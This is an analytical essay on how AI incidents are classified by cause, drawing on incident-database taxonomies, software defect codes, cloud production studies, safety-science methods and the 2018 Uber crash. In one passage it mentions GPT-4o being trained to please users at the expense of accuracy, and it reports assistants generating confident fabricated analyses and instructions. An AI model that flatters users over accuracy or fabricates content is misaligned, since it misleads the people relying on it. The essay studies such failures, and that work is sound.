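Staff at the AI Incident Database (AIID) wanted more detail than the three categories provide. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early AIID post, acknowledges that even with CSET's work the database "still lacks a rigorous technical taxonomy". Pittaras and McGregor (2022) began to build one in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Their Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical causes contributed to its failure.

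Annotators label the system's goal first, then its technology, then the causes of the failure. For a bad translation, they can usually read the goal straight from the news report. They then infer the technology and causes from their own expertise and earlier incidents involving translation systems. They link each label to a passage in the report and mark the label "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if they think it more likely than not.

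In the pilot, PhD-level specialists in machine learning and AI safety coded 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. CSET's students had assigned about 1.2 labels to each incident they could code.

The extra detail involved a lot of guesswork. Of the labels for goals, methods and causes, 51.32 per cent were only "potential" rather than "known", and the share was probably higher for causes. The published averages imply about 304 labels, of which 49 were goals and 148 were "known". Pittaras and McGregor write that goals are nearly always known. If all 49 were, only 99 of the 255 labels for methods and causes, or 39 per cent, were known.

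GMF therefore achieves high coverage partly by accepting guesses that a more cautious coder would have entered as "Unknown/unclear". This is sensible as long as the marker stays attached to the label, because a guess gives an engineer something to check. But earlier guesses influence later ones. An annotator who sees past translation failures labeled "limited dataset" is more likely to choose that label again, which gives the next annotator one more example. Some codes may therefore be common partly because annotators expected them.

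The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the five most frequent failure codes at each level of confidence. A dash in the table means the code is not in the top five for that level. GMF doesn't refer to specification, robustness or assurance, so the last column is an interpretation based on CSET's definitions.

| GMF failure code | Known | Potential | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 | Robustness |
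| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | – | Assurance, if control includes who can use the system |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | – | Assurance |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 | Robustness or specification |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | – | Specification, arguably |
| Limited dataset | – | 26 | Robustness or specification |
| Incomplete data attribute capture | – | 20 | Specification, arguably |
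| Underfitting | – | 15 | None |

Only two of the eight codes, generalization failure and lack of transparency, clearly fit one of the categories. Distributional bias and limited dataset raise the same difficulty as the skin-cancer app. "Misinformation generation hazard" describes what the system produced more than why. An analyst could call it a specification failure by arguing that the developer trained the model to write plausible text, which isn't necessarily true, but that is a theory about language models in general rather than a finding about the incident.

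The three categories, in the strict sense that researchers use, have no natural place for failures caused by underfitting. An underfitted model has not learned the patterns in its data well enough, so it performs badly even on ordinary inputs. Its builders may have set the right objective, the conditions may be normal and the staff may be watching closely. In March 2026, for example, a delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter because it failed to detect the glass, a common material on city streets.

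This gap could be large. Hoffmann concludes from the sample of 200 that organisations keep deploying AI for tasks it cannot yet perform reliably. MIT's label avoids the gap by combining lack of capability with lack of robustness, but analysts then cannot count the two separately. CSET's definitions avoid it by being so broad that an incapable system counts as a specification failure, and usually as a robustness failure too.

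Finer codes also age quickly. The most common known technology in GMF is visual object detection, with 74 incidents, while autonomous driving has 37 and chatbots have 18. The coded incidents evidently come mostly from before the spread of generative AI. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by other researchers, presents a separate taxonomy of generative AI failures and the results of applying it to 499 public incidents. The three categories have lasted better because they don't mention any technology, which helps anyone comparing incidents from different decades.

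### How little of the database anyone has coded

People have applied the three categories to only a small part of the AI Incident Database (AIID). By the end of July 2026, Atherton had added incidents numbered up to 1618. The 100 incidents in CSET's first edition are about 6 per cent of that number. The database's *List of taxonomies* no longer includes the first edition, although that edition's page is still online.

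Other taxonomies have done only somewhat better. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with labels from the second edition of CSET's taxonomy when the database held over 750. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that editors fill in basic details such as the date and the organisation involved for nearly every incident, but the taxonomy fields are optional and inconsistently completed. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the taxonomies the AIID hosts covers the whole database. MIT's own tracker covers the whole database because software assigns its labels, but those labels don't include specification, robustness or assurance.

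A language model could presumably assign those too, at little cost. That would increase the number of coded incidents, but the coding would be based on the same news reports the students read, with no better evidence about what went wrong inside the system.

Even coding every incident in the AIID would measure the categories' share of recorded incidents, not of all AI incidents. Editors' choices about what to add can change that share noticeably. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, including at least 15 about Kosovo, nearly all of them involving faked political images or videos. Atherton explains that reports about Kosovo's election prompted a search of earlier local coverage. Suppose that 50 of the 148 were technical failures that fit the three categories, none of them from Kosovo. The categories would then cover 34 per cent of the batch, or 38 per cent without those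 15 Kosovo incidents. The batch also includes a cluster of autonomous-vehicle incidents, which would raise coverage.

News coverage introduces a more persistent bias. Hoffmann thinks it overrepresents misuse, which has dominated recent debate about generative AI, and underrepresents less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm. If so, the true share of technical failures could be higher than 44.5 per cent, because journalists are more likely to report a scam that uses a celebrity's face than a benefits system that miscalculates. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. The estimate of a third to a half is therefore useful for planning to code the AIID, but not for judging how often AI systems fail.

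Collecting more news reports wouldn't solve this. The OECD's monitor gathers reports automatically and lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID. But it also depends on what journalists publish. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that causes are hard to determine from a system's observable behaviour, and proposes a mandatory government repository of first-hand reports where engineers could submit details anonymously.

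The companies that run the systems often have the missing information, but according to an essay from the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms is closely tied to legal liability, which discourages companies from sharing such a record. First-hand reports from their engineers could let analysts code many of the unknowns. The reports would help little with the scams and deepfakes, where the cause is usually clear but fits none of the three categories.

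## Cause codes from software engineering

Companies that run AI services keep records of production incidents, which are failures of a running service serious enough for an engineer to open a ticket, whether or not they harmed anyone outside the company. By the time an engineer closes the ticket, it usually names a cause and a repair. These tickets contain much of the technical detail that news reports lack. Software engineers were assigning cause codes to such faults long before anyone sorted AI failures into specification, robustness and assurance.

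Engineers mostly record which component failed, which change set off the fault and which fix removed it. In the invented pharmacy case, the component was the system prompt, the change was Monday's edit and the fix was to restore the deleted line. An engineer could find all of this in the prompt's version history without having to work out what the pharmacy chain had intended.

### A code built around the repair

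Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues developed a scheme at IBM for classifying software defects, which they described in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992). The programmer who corrects a defect assigns it one of eight types based on the correction.

| Defect type | What the correction changes |
|---|---|
| Function | The formal design, because a significant capability is wrong or missing |
| Interface | How a component communicates with other components or devices |
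| Checking | Logic that should validate data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | A few lines, such as a wrong starting value |
| Timing/serialization | How the program manages shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Libraries, version control or the handling of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | How the program carries out a task, with no change to the design |

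The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. Classification takes between less than a minute and four minutes per defect.

Chillarege and colleagues based the types on the repair because the programmer has just made the repair and knows what it involved. They rejected codes such as "where injected", which record the stage of development at which the mistake entered the software. Programmers can only guess at that, so the answers amount to an opinion survey. CSET's causal field has a similar weakness, because a student has to compare a system's behaviour with the intentions of people the student has never met.

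A team can learn little from the type of a single defect, but it can learn more from the distribution of types. Function defects, for example, should be common early in a project and rare by the final tests. Chillarege and colleagues reviewed the records of one component that had been difficult to develop. In the last of four periods, the number of defects almost doubled and nearly half were function defects, which suggested that the team needed another design review more than further testing. The researchers already knew that the project had gone badly, so their review shows only that the team could have used the codes to detect the problem.

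The scheme separately records a defect's trigger, the condition that allowed the defect to surface, such as heavy load or a new hardware platform. When researchers coded cases of a type of memory corruption in IBM's MVS operating system, boundary conditions (values at the edge of what the program allows) were the most common trigger. Timing, which many people at IBM had believed was the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4 per cent. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would therefore find more of these defects than testing on many hardware configurations, at the same cost or less. IBM could not have learned this from the label "robustness failure", because the label fits both triggers.

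Researchers still use the eight types. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses them to vary the bugs it plants in programs, because a language model that chooses its own bugs tends to keep producing checking defects. The benchmark leaves out function and documentation defects, which nobody can create by editing a line of code.

The scheme is harder to apply to prompts. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) treats the prompt as the source code of a system built on a large language model (LLM), because the prompt determines how the model behaves. On that view, the pharmacy's deleted line is a "missing" defect, but its type is debatable. It could be an assignment defect because the repair is a single line, or a checking defect because the line made the chatbot check whether a question concerned a child. The types are hard to distinguish here because a starting value and a validation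 check, which look different in a programming language, are both written as English sentences in a prompt.

An AIID editor would have a more basic problem because news reports seldom describe the repair. Even an engineer has to wait for the repair, and in a cloud service the first measure that works often doesn't repair the fault.

### Coding the failures of cloud services

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for other companies. They collected hundreds of thousands of tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. To analyze causes, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed root-cause explanation and excluded false alarms. Microsoft's policy prevented them from publishing how many remained, so the results are percentages of an unknown total.

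Infrastructure problems, including worn-out hardware, network faults and storage faults, were the most common root cause, at 27.2 per cent. Configuration issues, such as an engineer setting up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed, followed at 24.5 per cent. Code bugs accounted for 21.5 per cent, incorrect use by customers for 14.1 per cent, and operation errors, such as letting a credential expire, for 12.7 per cent.

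Two researchers coded the incidents independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for root causes. That is much higher than the agreement usually reported for harm databases, but it is a best case, because the researchers labelled the incidents several times and kept the most consistent round.

Chen and colleagues usefully coded symptoms and fixes separately from causes. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent with a code fix. They rolled back a change in 15.2 per cent and improvised a fix in 22.4 per cent, and in 19.7 per cent the service recovered by itself. When customers are waiting, engineers want to restore the service as fast as possible, and writing, testing and releasing new code is slow.

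These are mitigations, which end an incident, but many of them are not corrective actions. Rolling back a faulty update restores the service, but somebody still has to find the bug before releasing the update again. Chillarege and colleagues wanted programmers to choose a defect type based on the *eventual* correction. A company that coded its incidents by the first successful fix would mostly record rollbacks and learn little about what to change.

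*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers a narrower part of the system, inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, analysed all 156 incidents rated 2 or 2.5 on the company's severity scale in an inference service between April and June 2025. They used four categories, with a rulebook listing the situations that belong in each.

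The inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, accounted for 94 incidents (60 per cent), mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources. Infrastructure accounted for 31 (20 per cent), model configuration for 25 (16 per cent) and operations, such as badly set alerts, for 6 (4 per cent). To test the rulebook, the researchers had 31 incidents labelled a second time and calculated a kappa of 0.89, which would require the labels to match on about 29 of them.

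Infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in Chen and colleagues' study, but in the other study it causes a third as many as the inference engine. Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies define their categories. Chen and colleagues had no category for the inference engine, so they would have had to file an overloaded engine under something else, most likely infrastructure or configuration.

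Configuration mistakes show the effect of these boundaries more clearly. Ranganathan and colleagues put wrong deployment templates under infrastructure, wrong request headers under model configuration and wrong alert settings under operations. Configuration mistakes across the three categories total about 34 incidents, or 22 per cent, close to the 24.5 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. A manager who read only the category totals would underestimate how often configuration mistakes caused incidents.

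The main advantage of these codes is that engineers can act on them. In the inference service, for example, some long requests coded "engine timeout" timed out although the model eventually finished its answer. The team began sending answers in pieces as the model produced them and made other changes to keep connections open. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72 per cent in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March. The researchers chose this before-and-after comparison as an illustration, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

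### Faults between components

Many AI products combine several components, such as a program that searches a company's documents, a language model that writes an answer from the results, and another program that decides which of them to call next. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) coded 150 incidents in such systems and grouped 23 failure modes by where the failure began.

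Retrieval, the step that finds relevant documents, accounted for 38 incidents. Another 31 began with generation, where the model writes its output, and 29 with tools, for example when an outside service responded too slowly. Orchestration, which coordinates the other components, accounted for 28, including cases of endless retries. The remaining 24 were integration failures, in which components exchanged data in incompatible forms.

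In one company's system, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Nobody updated the embedding model that processed users' questions. The retriever could no longer match questions to documents properly but still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

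Paul and Nandy's taxonomy has a code for this under retrieval, "index drift". An engineer who reads it knows to check whether the index and the questions use the same embedding model. Of the three categories, robustness is defensible because conditions had changed, and assurance because nobody noticed the problem for nine days, but neither would lead an engineer to the index.

Of the 150 incidents, 51 per cent were silent, meaning that the system passed its health checks while giving wrong results. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects supplied 97 of the incidents, and companies' own reports supplied 53. Two researchers reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their labels. Paul and Nandy explicitly exclude organisational failures, such as having too few staff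 on call.

AI coding tools also have many components around a model. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,864 bugs that users reported in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each bug has separate codes for its type, root cause, symptom and location in the software, so an engineer can look up bugs with the same symptom but different causes.

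The largest group of root causes was faulty connections to other software, at 21.4 per cent, followed by configuration and setup at 15.9 per cent. "AI logic and behaviour" accounted for only 10 per cent, or 385 bugs. That includes 80 cases in which the tool misidentified a model or what the user's subscription allowed, and without them the share is about 8 per cent.

The figure is low partly because of how Zhang and colleagues define a bug. They don't count a model's ordinary inaccuracy unless the tool consistently gets the same kind of request wrong, and they note that users rarely report such inaccuracy. The 10 per cent therefore probably excludes faults such as occasionally deleting the wrong file, which the file's owner might consider the most serious in the product. The researchers also used only closed reports, which may favour problems that developers know how to fix.

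Other evidence suggests that faults around the model are common. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models, and found that the main reliability problems came from the environment, configuration and deployment rather than from flaws in the models. Paul and Nandy give its figure for environment and infrastructure faults as 45.7 per cent.

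Finding such a fault can be difficult because the error often appears somewhere else. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) collected 146 defects in software that uses language models and sorted them into problems with prompts and context, the interface to the model, connected tools, and system settings. In one case, users asked an assistant "what can you do?" and it searched the web instead of describing itself. The part that chooses between assistants looked responsible, but the cause was a missing prompt for such questions. In another, a program failed to start because a configuration file didn't list a required package. A coder who relied on the error message would have chosen the wrong component in both cases.

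### Which codes have a counterpart

The table compares the main production codes with specification, robustness and assurance. The last column is an interpretation based on researchers' strict use of the three categories. Under CSET's looser definition, nearly every row would be a specification failure, because no operator intends an outage.

| Code | Collection | Share | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
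| Infrastructure | Generative AI cloud services | 27% | None |
| Configuration | Generative AI cloud services | 25% | Usually none |
| Code bug | Generative AI cloud services | 22% | None |
| Customer's incorrect use | Generative AI cloud services | 14% | Robustness, if the service should have coped |
| Operation error | Generative AI cloud services | 13% | None |
| Inference engine | Inference service | 60% | Robustness, if heavy load is unusual |
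| Operations | Inference service | 4% | Assurance, for missing or faulty alerts |
| Retrieval | Systems with several components | 25% | Robustness, for changed questions or documents |
| Generation | Systems with several components | 21% | Robustness, arguably |
| Tools, orchestration and integration | Systems with several components | 54% | Mostly none |
| Connections, configuration and setup | AI coding tools | 37% | None |
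| AI logic and behaviour | AI coding tools | 10% | Specification or robustness |

Most of the failures that fall outside the specification, robustness and assurance categories are ordinary software and hardware faults. A worn-out graphics chip, an expired credential or a missing package can stop a system even when its builders gave it the right objective, conditions are normal and staff are watching closely.

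Robustness has the most counterparts among the cause codes, but its coverage depends on what counts as unusual. Timeouts and exhausted resources make up 69 per cent of the inference engine failures, or about 65 of the 156 incidents in that service. Robustness could cover most of these if a surge in traffic counts as unusual. But a popular service should expect surges, which would make these incidents failures of capacity planning, and none of the three categories covers those. Either way, the engineer would need to add chips or limit requests.

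A few production codes come close to assurance. Ranganathan and colleagues' operations category includes missing measurements, badly set alerts and slow detection when few people are using a model. The label "assurance failure" fits all of these, but a team couldn't tell from it which one to fix.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

An incident can be caused by one component and go unnoticed because of another, and a single component code cannot show both. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) offers a way to record them. Wu runs a personal assistant built from AI agents, with about 40 scheduled jobs, and wrote a full post-mortem for each of 22 failures between April and June 2026 that went unnoticed while every automated check reported success.

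Each post-mortem identifies three layers. The *trigger* is the event that started the failure, the *amplifier* is the design flaw that let it spread, and the *concealer* is whatever would have revealed it but was missing. In the report's terms, these layers are roles that contributing factors can play.

One of the jobs summarises about 290 notes every night. A malformed character in text from the web caused a request to fail, which was the trigger. A logging function then wrote the error messages into the same stream as the notes' content, so the next step stored them as if they were notes. That was the amplifier. Nothing checked whether the stored text was an error message, a gap that can reasonably be called the concealer. A language model read the errors, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine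 digest. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

An engineer who recorded only the trigger as the cause would remove the malformed character, and the next unexpected input would cause the same trouble. Wu's most effective repair was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate stream. This removed the amplifier, so a future error could still stop the job but could no longer become material for a story. Wu reports that for every failure that recurred, only the trigger had been fixed.

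The pharmacy case fits the scheme well. Monday's edit was the trigger, the amplifier was a system that sent every edit to customers without review, and the concealer was a dashboard nobody had to read. Assurance is quite close to "concealer", since both concern why people failed to notice or stop a problem. Robustness could describe either of the other layers in Wu's example, because the character was an unusual input and the software handled it badly. An engineer who read only "robustness" would not know which of the two to fix, and according to Wu's records, whether the failure returns depends on which one is fixed.

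Wu's scheme also separates the trigger from the defect, as Chillarege and colleagues did. They used the trigger to help a team decide what to test, while Wu uses it mainly to warn analysts against ending an investigation there.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. It comes from one system, whose owner classified the failures with help from Anthropic's Claude and without independent coders. Claude also helped to build the system and drafted the paper. Wu's collection includes only silent failures that were eventually noticed, and a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70 per cent of them. An audit of 15 failures found that the existing governance checks would not have fully caught any of them in advance, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

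### Operators' records and harm databases

These percentages describe different events from those in the AIID, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show that infrastructure causes a quarter of AI failures, or that only a tenth involve the model's behaviour.

Most production incidents are outages, delays or failed deployments. Chen and colleagues found that only 14.5 per cent of the incidents they studied involved invalid output, meaning a poor response or a malfunctioning content filter. In Ranganathan and colleagues' sample, about 5 of the 156 incidents did. The harm in the AIID, by contrast, often comes from systems that are running normally, as it would if a chatbot recommended an adult dose for a child.

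The pharmacy's own records might therefore omit its worst week. The chatbot answered every question promptly, no server failed and no alarm went off, so perhaps nobody would have opened a ticket until the father complained. If the chatbot had instead been offline for an afternoon, the pharmacy would have had a ticket with a clear cause, and no journalist would have written about it. Some outages hurt people, for example when a hospital depends on the service, but a severity rating mostly reflects how much an incident affects customers' use of the service.

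Researchers have also tried applying developers' concepts to a harm database. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and turned their worries into eight categories. Two of the researchers then assigned one or more categories to each of the 874 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71 in two practice rounds before they labelled the rest.

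| Developers' concern | AIID incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 18 | 2.1% |
| Pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% |

The leading category is broader than robustness in the alignment sense. It includes cases where language models invent facts or driving software runs red lights, whether or not the conditions were unusual. Its share is nearly twice the MIT AI Risk Repository's 26 per cent for a similar label, probably in large part because Gao and colleagues allowed several labels per incident.

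The gap between developers' concerns and recorded incidents is widest for data. In a survey of 86 practitioners, 97 per cent considered the content of fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt an existing model, very or extremely important, but only 7.6 per cent of incidents received that label. Gao and colleagues point out that the AIID records failures as users see them, so it underreports problems with data. A journalist can see that a chatbot insulted somebody, but usually not which training examples led it to do so. The 7.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often bad data causes harm.

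The same study found that practitioners gave irresponsible or unintended use the lowest importance score, although it appears in nearly a third of the incidents. Operators' records could have a similar blind spot, because an operator's cause code partly reflects who the operator thinks should make a change. When a customer's "wrong usage" makes a model return unexpected content, Microsoft's engineers may advise the customer to change the prompt, and Chen and colleagues count this as an external fix. An outside investigator might call the same event a robustness failure, arguing that the model should have handled an awkward prompt.

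Sample selection may also help explain the high coverage in the production studies. Chen and colleagues kept only tickets with a detailed root cause, and Paul and Nandy required a documented root-cause analysis, so neither sample contained unexplained incidents to mark as unknown. CSET's students had no such filter and marked 22 incidents as unknown. An engineering taxonomy would probably also leave many incidents unclassified if applied to the same news reports.

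### What one component code can hide

Chen and colleagues gave each incident a single root cause, choosing the one most prominent in the ticket and the engineers' discussion. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Rules like these make coding faster and raise agreement between coders, but they discard contributing factors. The second rule also lets the summary's writer influence the code by mentioning one cause before another.

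In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, somebody deployed an invalid model, and a bug suppressed the error that the software should have reported, so the model kept answering requests. They classify this as a code bug, which is correct but leaves out the mistake of deploying the model. Wu's scheme would record the deployment as the trigger and the suppressed error as the concealer, and a team could fix both.

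Detection problems are especially likely to be missing from counts of root causes. Automated checks missed 41 of the 156 incidents in the inference service, but only 6 have the operations code, which covers missing measurements and badly set alerts under the rulebook. Some of the 41 may have been too unusual for any reasonable alert to catch. Still, an analyst who counted only root causes would conclude that monitoring was a minor problem, even though it missed about a quarter of the incidents. CSET's field would at least let a coder record assurance alongside another cause.

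A more serious problem is that a model can behave badly even when every component works. Wu describes an assistant that saved a system alert in its chat history as an ordinary message. When the user later asked about something else, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Wu argues that the model was continuing plausibly from the text it was given, as its training had prepared it to do. The code "generation failure" would identify where the false instructions came from, but not why the model produced them. The repair was to keep alerts out of the conversation.

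That fault was in the software, where an engineer could find it. But if developers train a model to please users at the expense of accuracy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the servers and code can still work correctly. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, this would be the symptom "response quality degradation", with no obvious matching root cause. Zhang and colleagues' "instruction noncompliance", which covers 145 bugs, similarly describes what the model did wrong but not why.

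Specification, in the strict sense, does cover this kind of cause. An operator could add "training objective" to its list of components, next to the prompt and the configuration file. But the coder would need evidence from whoever trained the model, and a company that rents the model from a supplier may have no way to get it.

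## Cause codes from safety science

An engineer who codes incidents by component can record that an alert was missing, but not that a manager had cut the job of the person who used to watch for problems. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents have long treated such organisational failures as causes. Two of their methods suit AI incidents. HFACS is a list of codes for human error and the conditions behind it, and CAST is a procedure for explaining why a whole organisation failed to prevent an accident.

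### HFACS and its four levels

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation. An analyst looks for causes at four levels, starting with the people closest to the accident and working up through the organisation. The table applies these levels to the invented pharmacy chatbot.

| Level | What the analyst looks for | The pharmacy case |
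|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and broken rules by the people directly involved | An employee deletes the line about children's doses |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of those people and their surroundings | Customers keep complaining that the answers are too long |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor planning or oversight by managers | No manager assigns anyone to the dashboard |
| Organisational influences | Policies, resources and culture | The chain has no rule that a second person must approve prompt edits |

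The analyst then chooses a more specific category within each level, from 19 in all. Unsafe acts, for example, divide into errors and violations, and violations are either routine, meaning that managers tolerate them, or exceptional. A company might reasonably discipline one employee for an exceptional violation, but if everyone routinely breaks the rule, it needs to change how it supervises them.

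Shappell and Wiegmann designed HFACS for human error, so the chatbot's wrong answer doesn't fit easily into its categories. At most, an analyst could treat the model as part of the employee's technical surroundings, which HFACS classes as a precondition. A developer could not learn from that code why the model quoted an adult dose.

### CAST and the control structure

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is based on STAMP, an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Most investigators look for a chain of events that leads back to a root cause. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), Leveson objects that investigators who do this tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook the wider conditions that could help prevent the next accident. She instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, an accident happens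 because no person or mechanism enforced a limit on what the system could do.

A controller in this sense can be a thermostat, a driver, a manager or a regulator. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of the process. Accidents often happen because that model is wrong. The controller may then take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

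After an accident, an analyst using CAST works through roughly five steps:

1. Identify the loss and the safety limit that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the control actions that were inadequate or missing.
4. Ask why each of them made sense to the controller at the time.
5. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole and recommend changes.

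The fourth step is the most distinctive. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for systems of several AI agents, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free because analysts ask why and how an accident happened rather than who was at fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to assume that people were generally trying to avoid failure and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. If an investigator concludes only that an operator broke a rule, the company may replace the operator, but the next one will work under the same conditions.

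### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 is a good case for comparing these methods because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data, video of its operator and the company's cooperation. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before impact.

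The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out where she was going. It sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers.

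The software determined that the woman was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

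The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

The board ruled that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe write that the board declared safety culture to be the official cause, which overstates its role in the ruling.

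Most of these findings fit HFACS categories. Using the phone was an unsafe act, and probably a routine violation rather than an exceptional one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber was already punishing the unsafe acts it found, but this did not prevent the crash.

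The main precondition was automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a system less carefully when it seldom fails. At the level of supervision, managers filmed every operator but rarely looked at the recordings. At the organisational level, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

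The NTSB did not use CAST, but its report contains much of what a CAST analyst would need.

| Controller | Inadequate control | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Held back from braking for a second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Its designers feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres |
| Operator | Watched a phone instead of the road | The car seldom needed help, and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode |
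| Supervisors | Rarely reviewed the video | They usually waited for a report, and nobody had reported this operator |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator from each car about five months earlier | A new tablet had simplified the note-taking, and one operator per car allowed more cars on the road |
| Uber's engineers | Switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands |

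The last column needs some caution. Uber gave its reasons after somebody had died, and the operator's reason is an inference.

Each decision seems defensible on its own, but together they were dangerous. The designers let the software wait because they expected the operator to step in. The managers then removed the colleague who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone. With Volvo's system switched off, nothing else in the car would brake hard. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and varied the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when a British test centre re-created the crash with a dummy, the car also stopped in time or slowed significantly.

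### What the three categories keep and lose

An analyst could defend all three labels for Tempe. Specification fits because Uber designed the software without jaywalkers in mind and programmed it not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Assurance fits because the person who was supposed to monitor the car wasn't doing so. Robustness fits less well because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met jaywalkers, even though a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road looks like an unusual input.

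These labels are useful because they record that the software failed as well as the operator, which a reader of the probable cause alone would miss. The specification label also points fairly directly to some of the repairs. Uber later changed the software to predict jaywalking and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

A record that lists "specification" beside "assurance" doesn't show that one design choice depended on the other, even though suppressing the brakes for a second is much more dangerous if nobody is watching. An HFACS analysis would have the same problem, because it would also produce a list. A CAST diagram is better here. An arrow from the operator to the software would show that the designers expected the operator to step in, and a missing arrow in the other direction would show that the software sent no warning when the delay began.

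The labels also don't show who needed to act. "Assurance" could refer to the operator, the 16 supervisors in Tempe, the managers who removed the second operator from each car, or the state of Arizona, which did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. Each could fix different things. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and set up a safety department independent of the engineers. An analyst could file all three changes under assurance, so a company that had made only one of them could still say it had dealt with its assurance failure.

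### Does alignment vocabulary neglect organisations?

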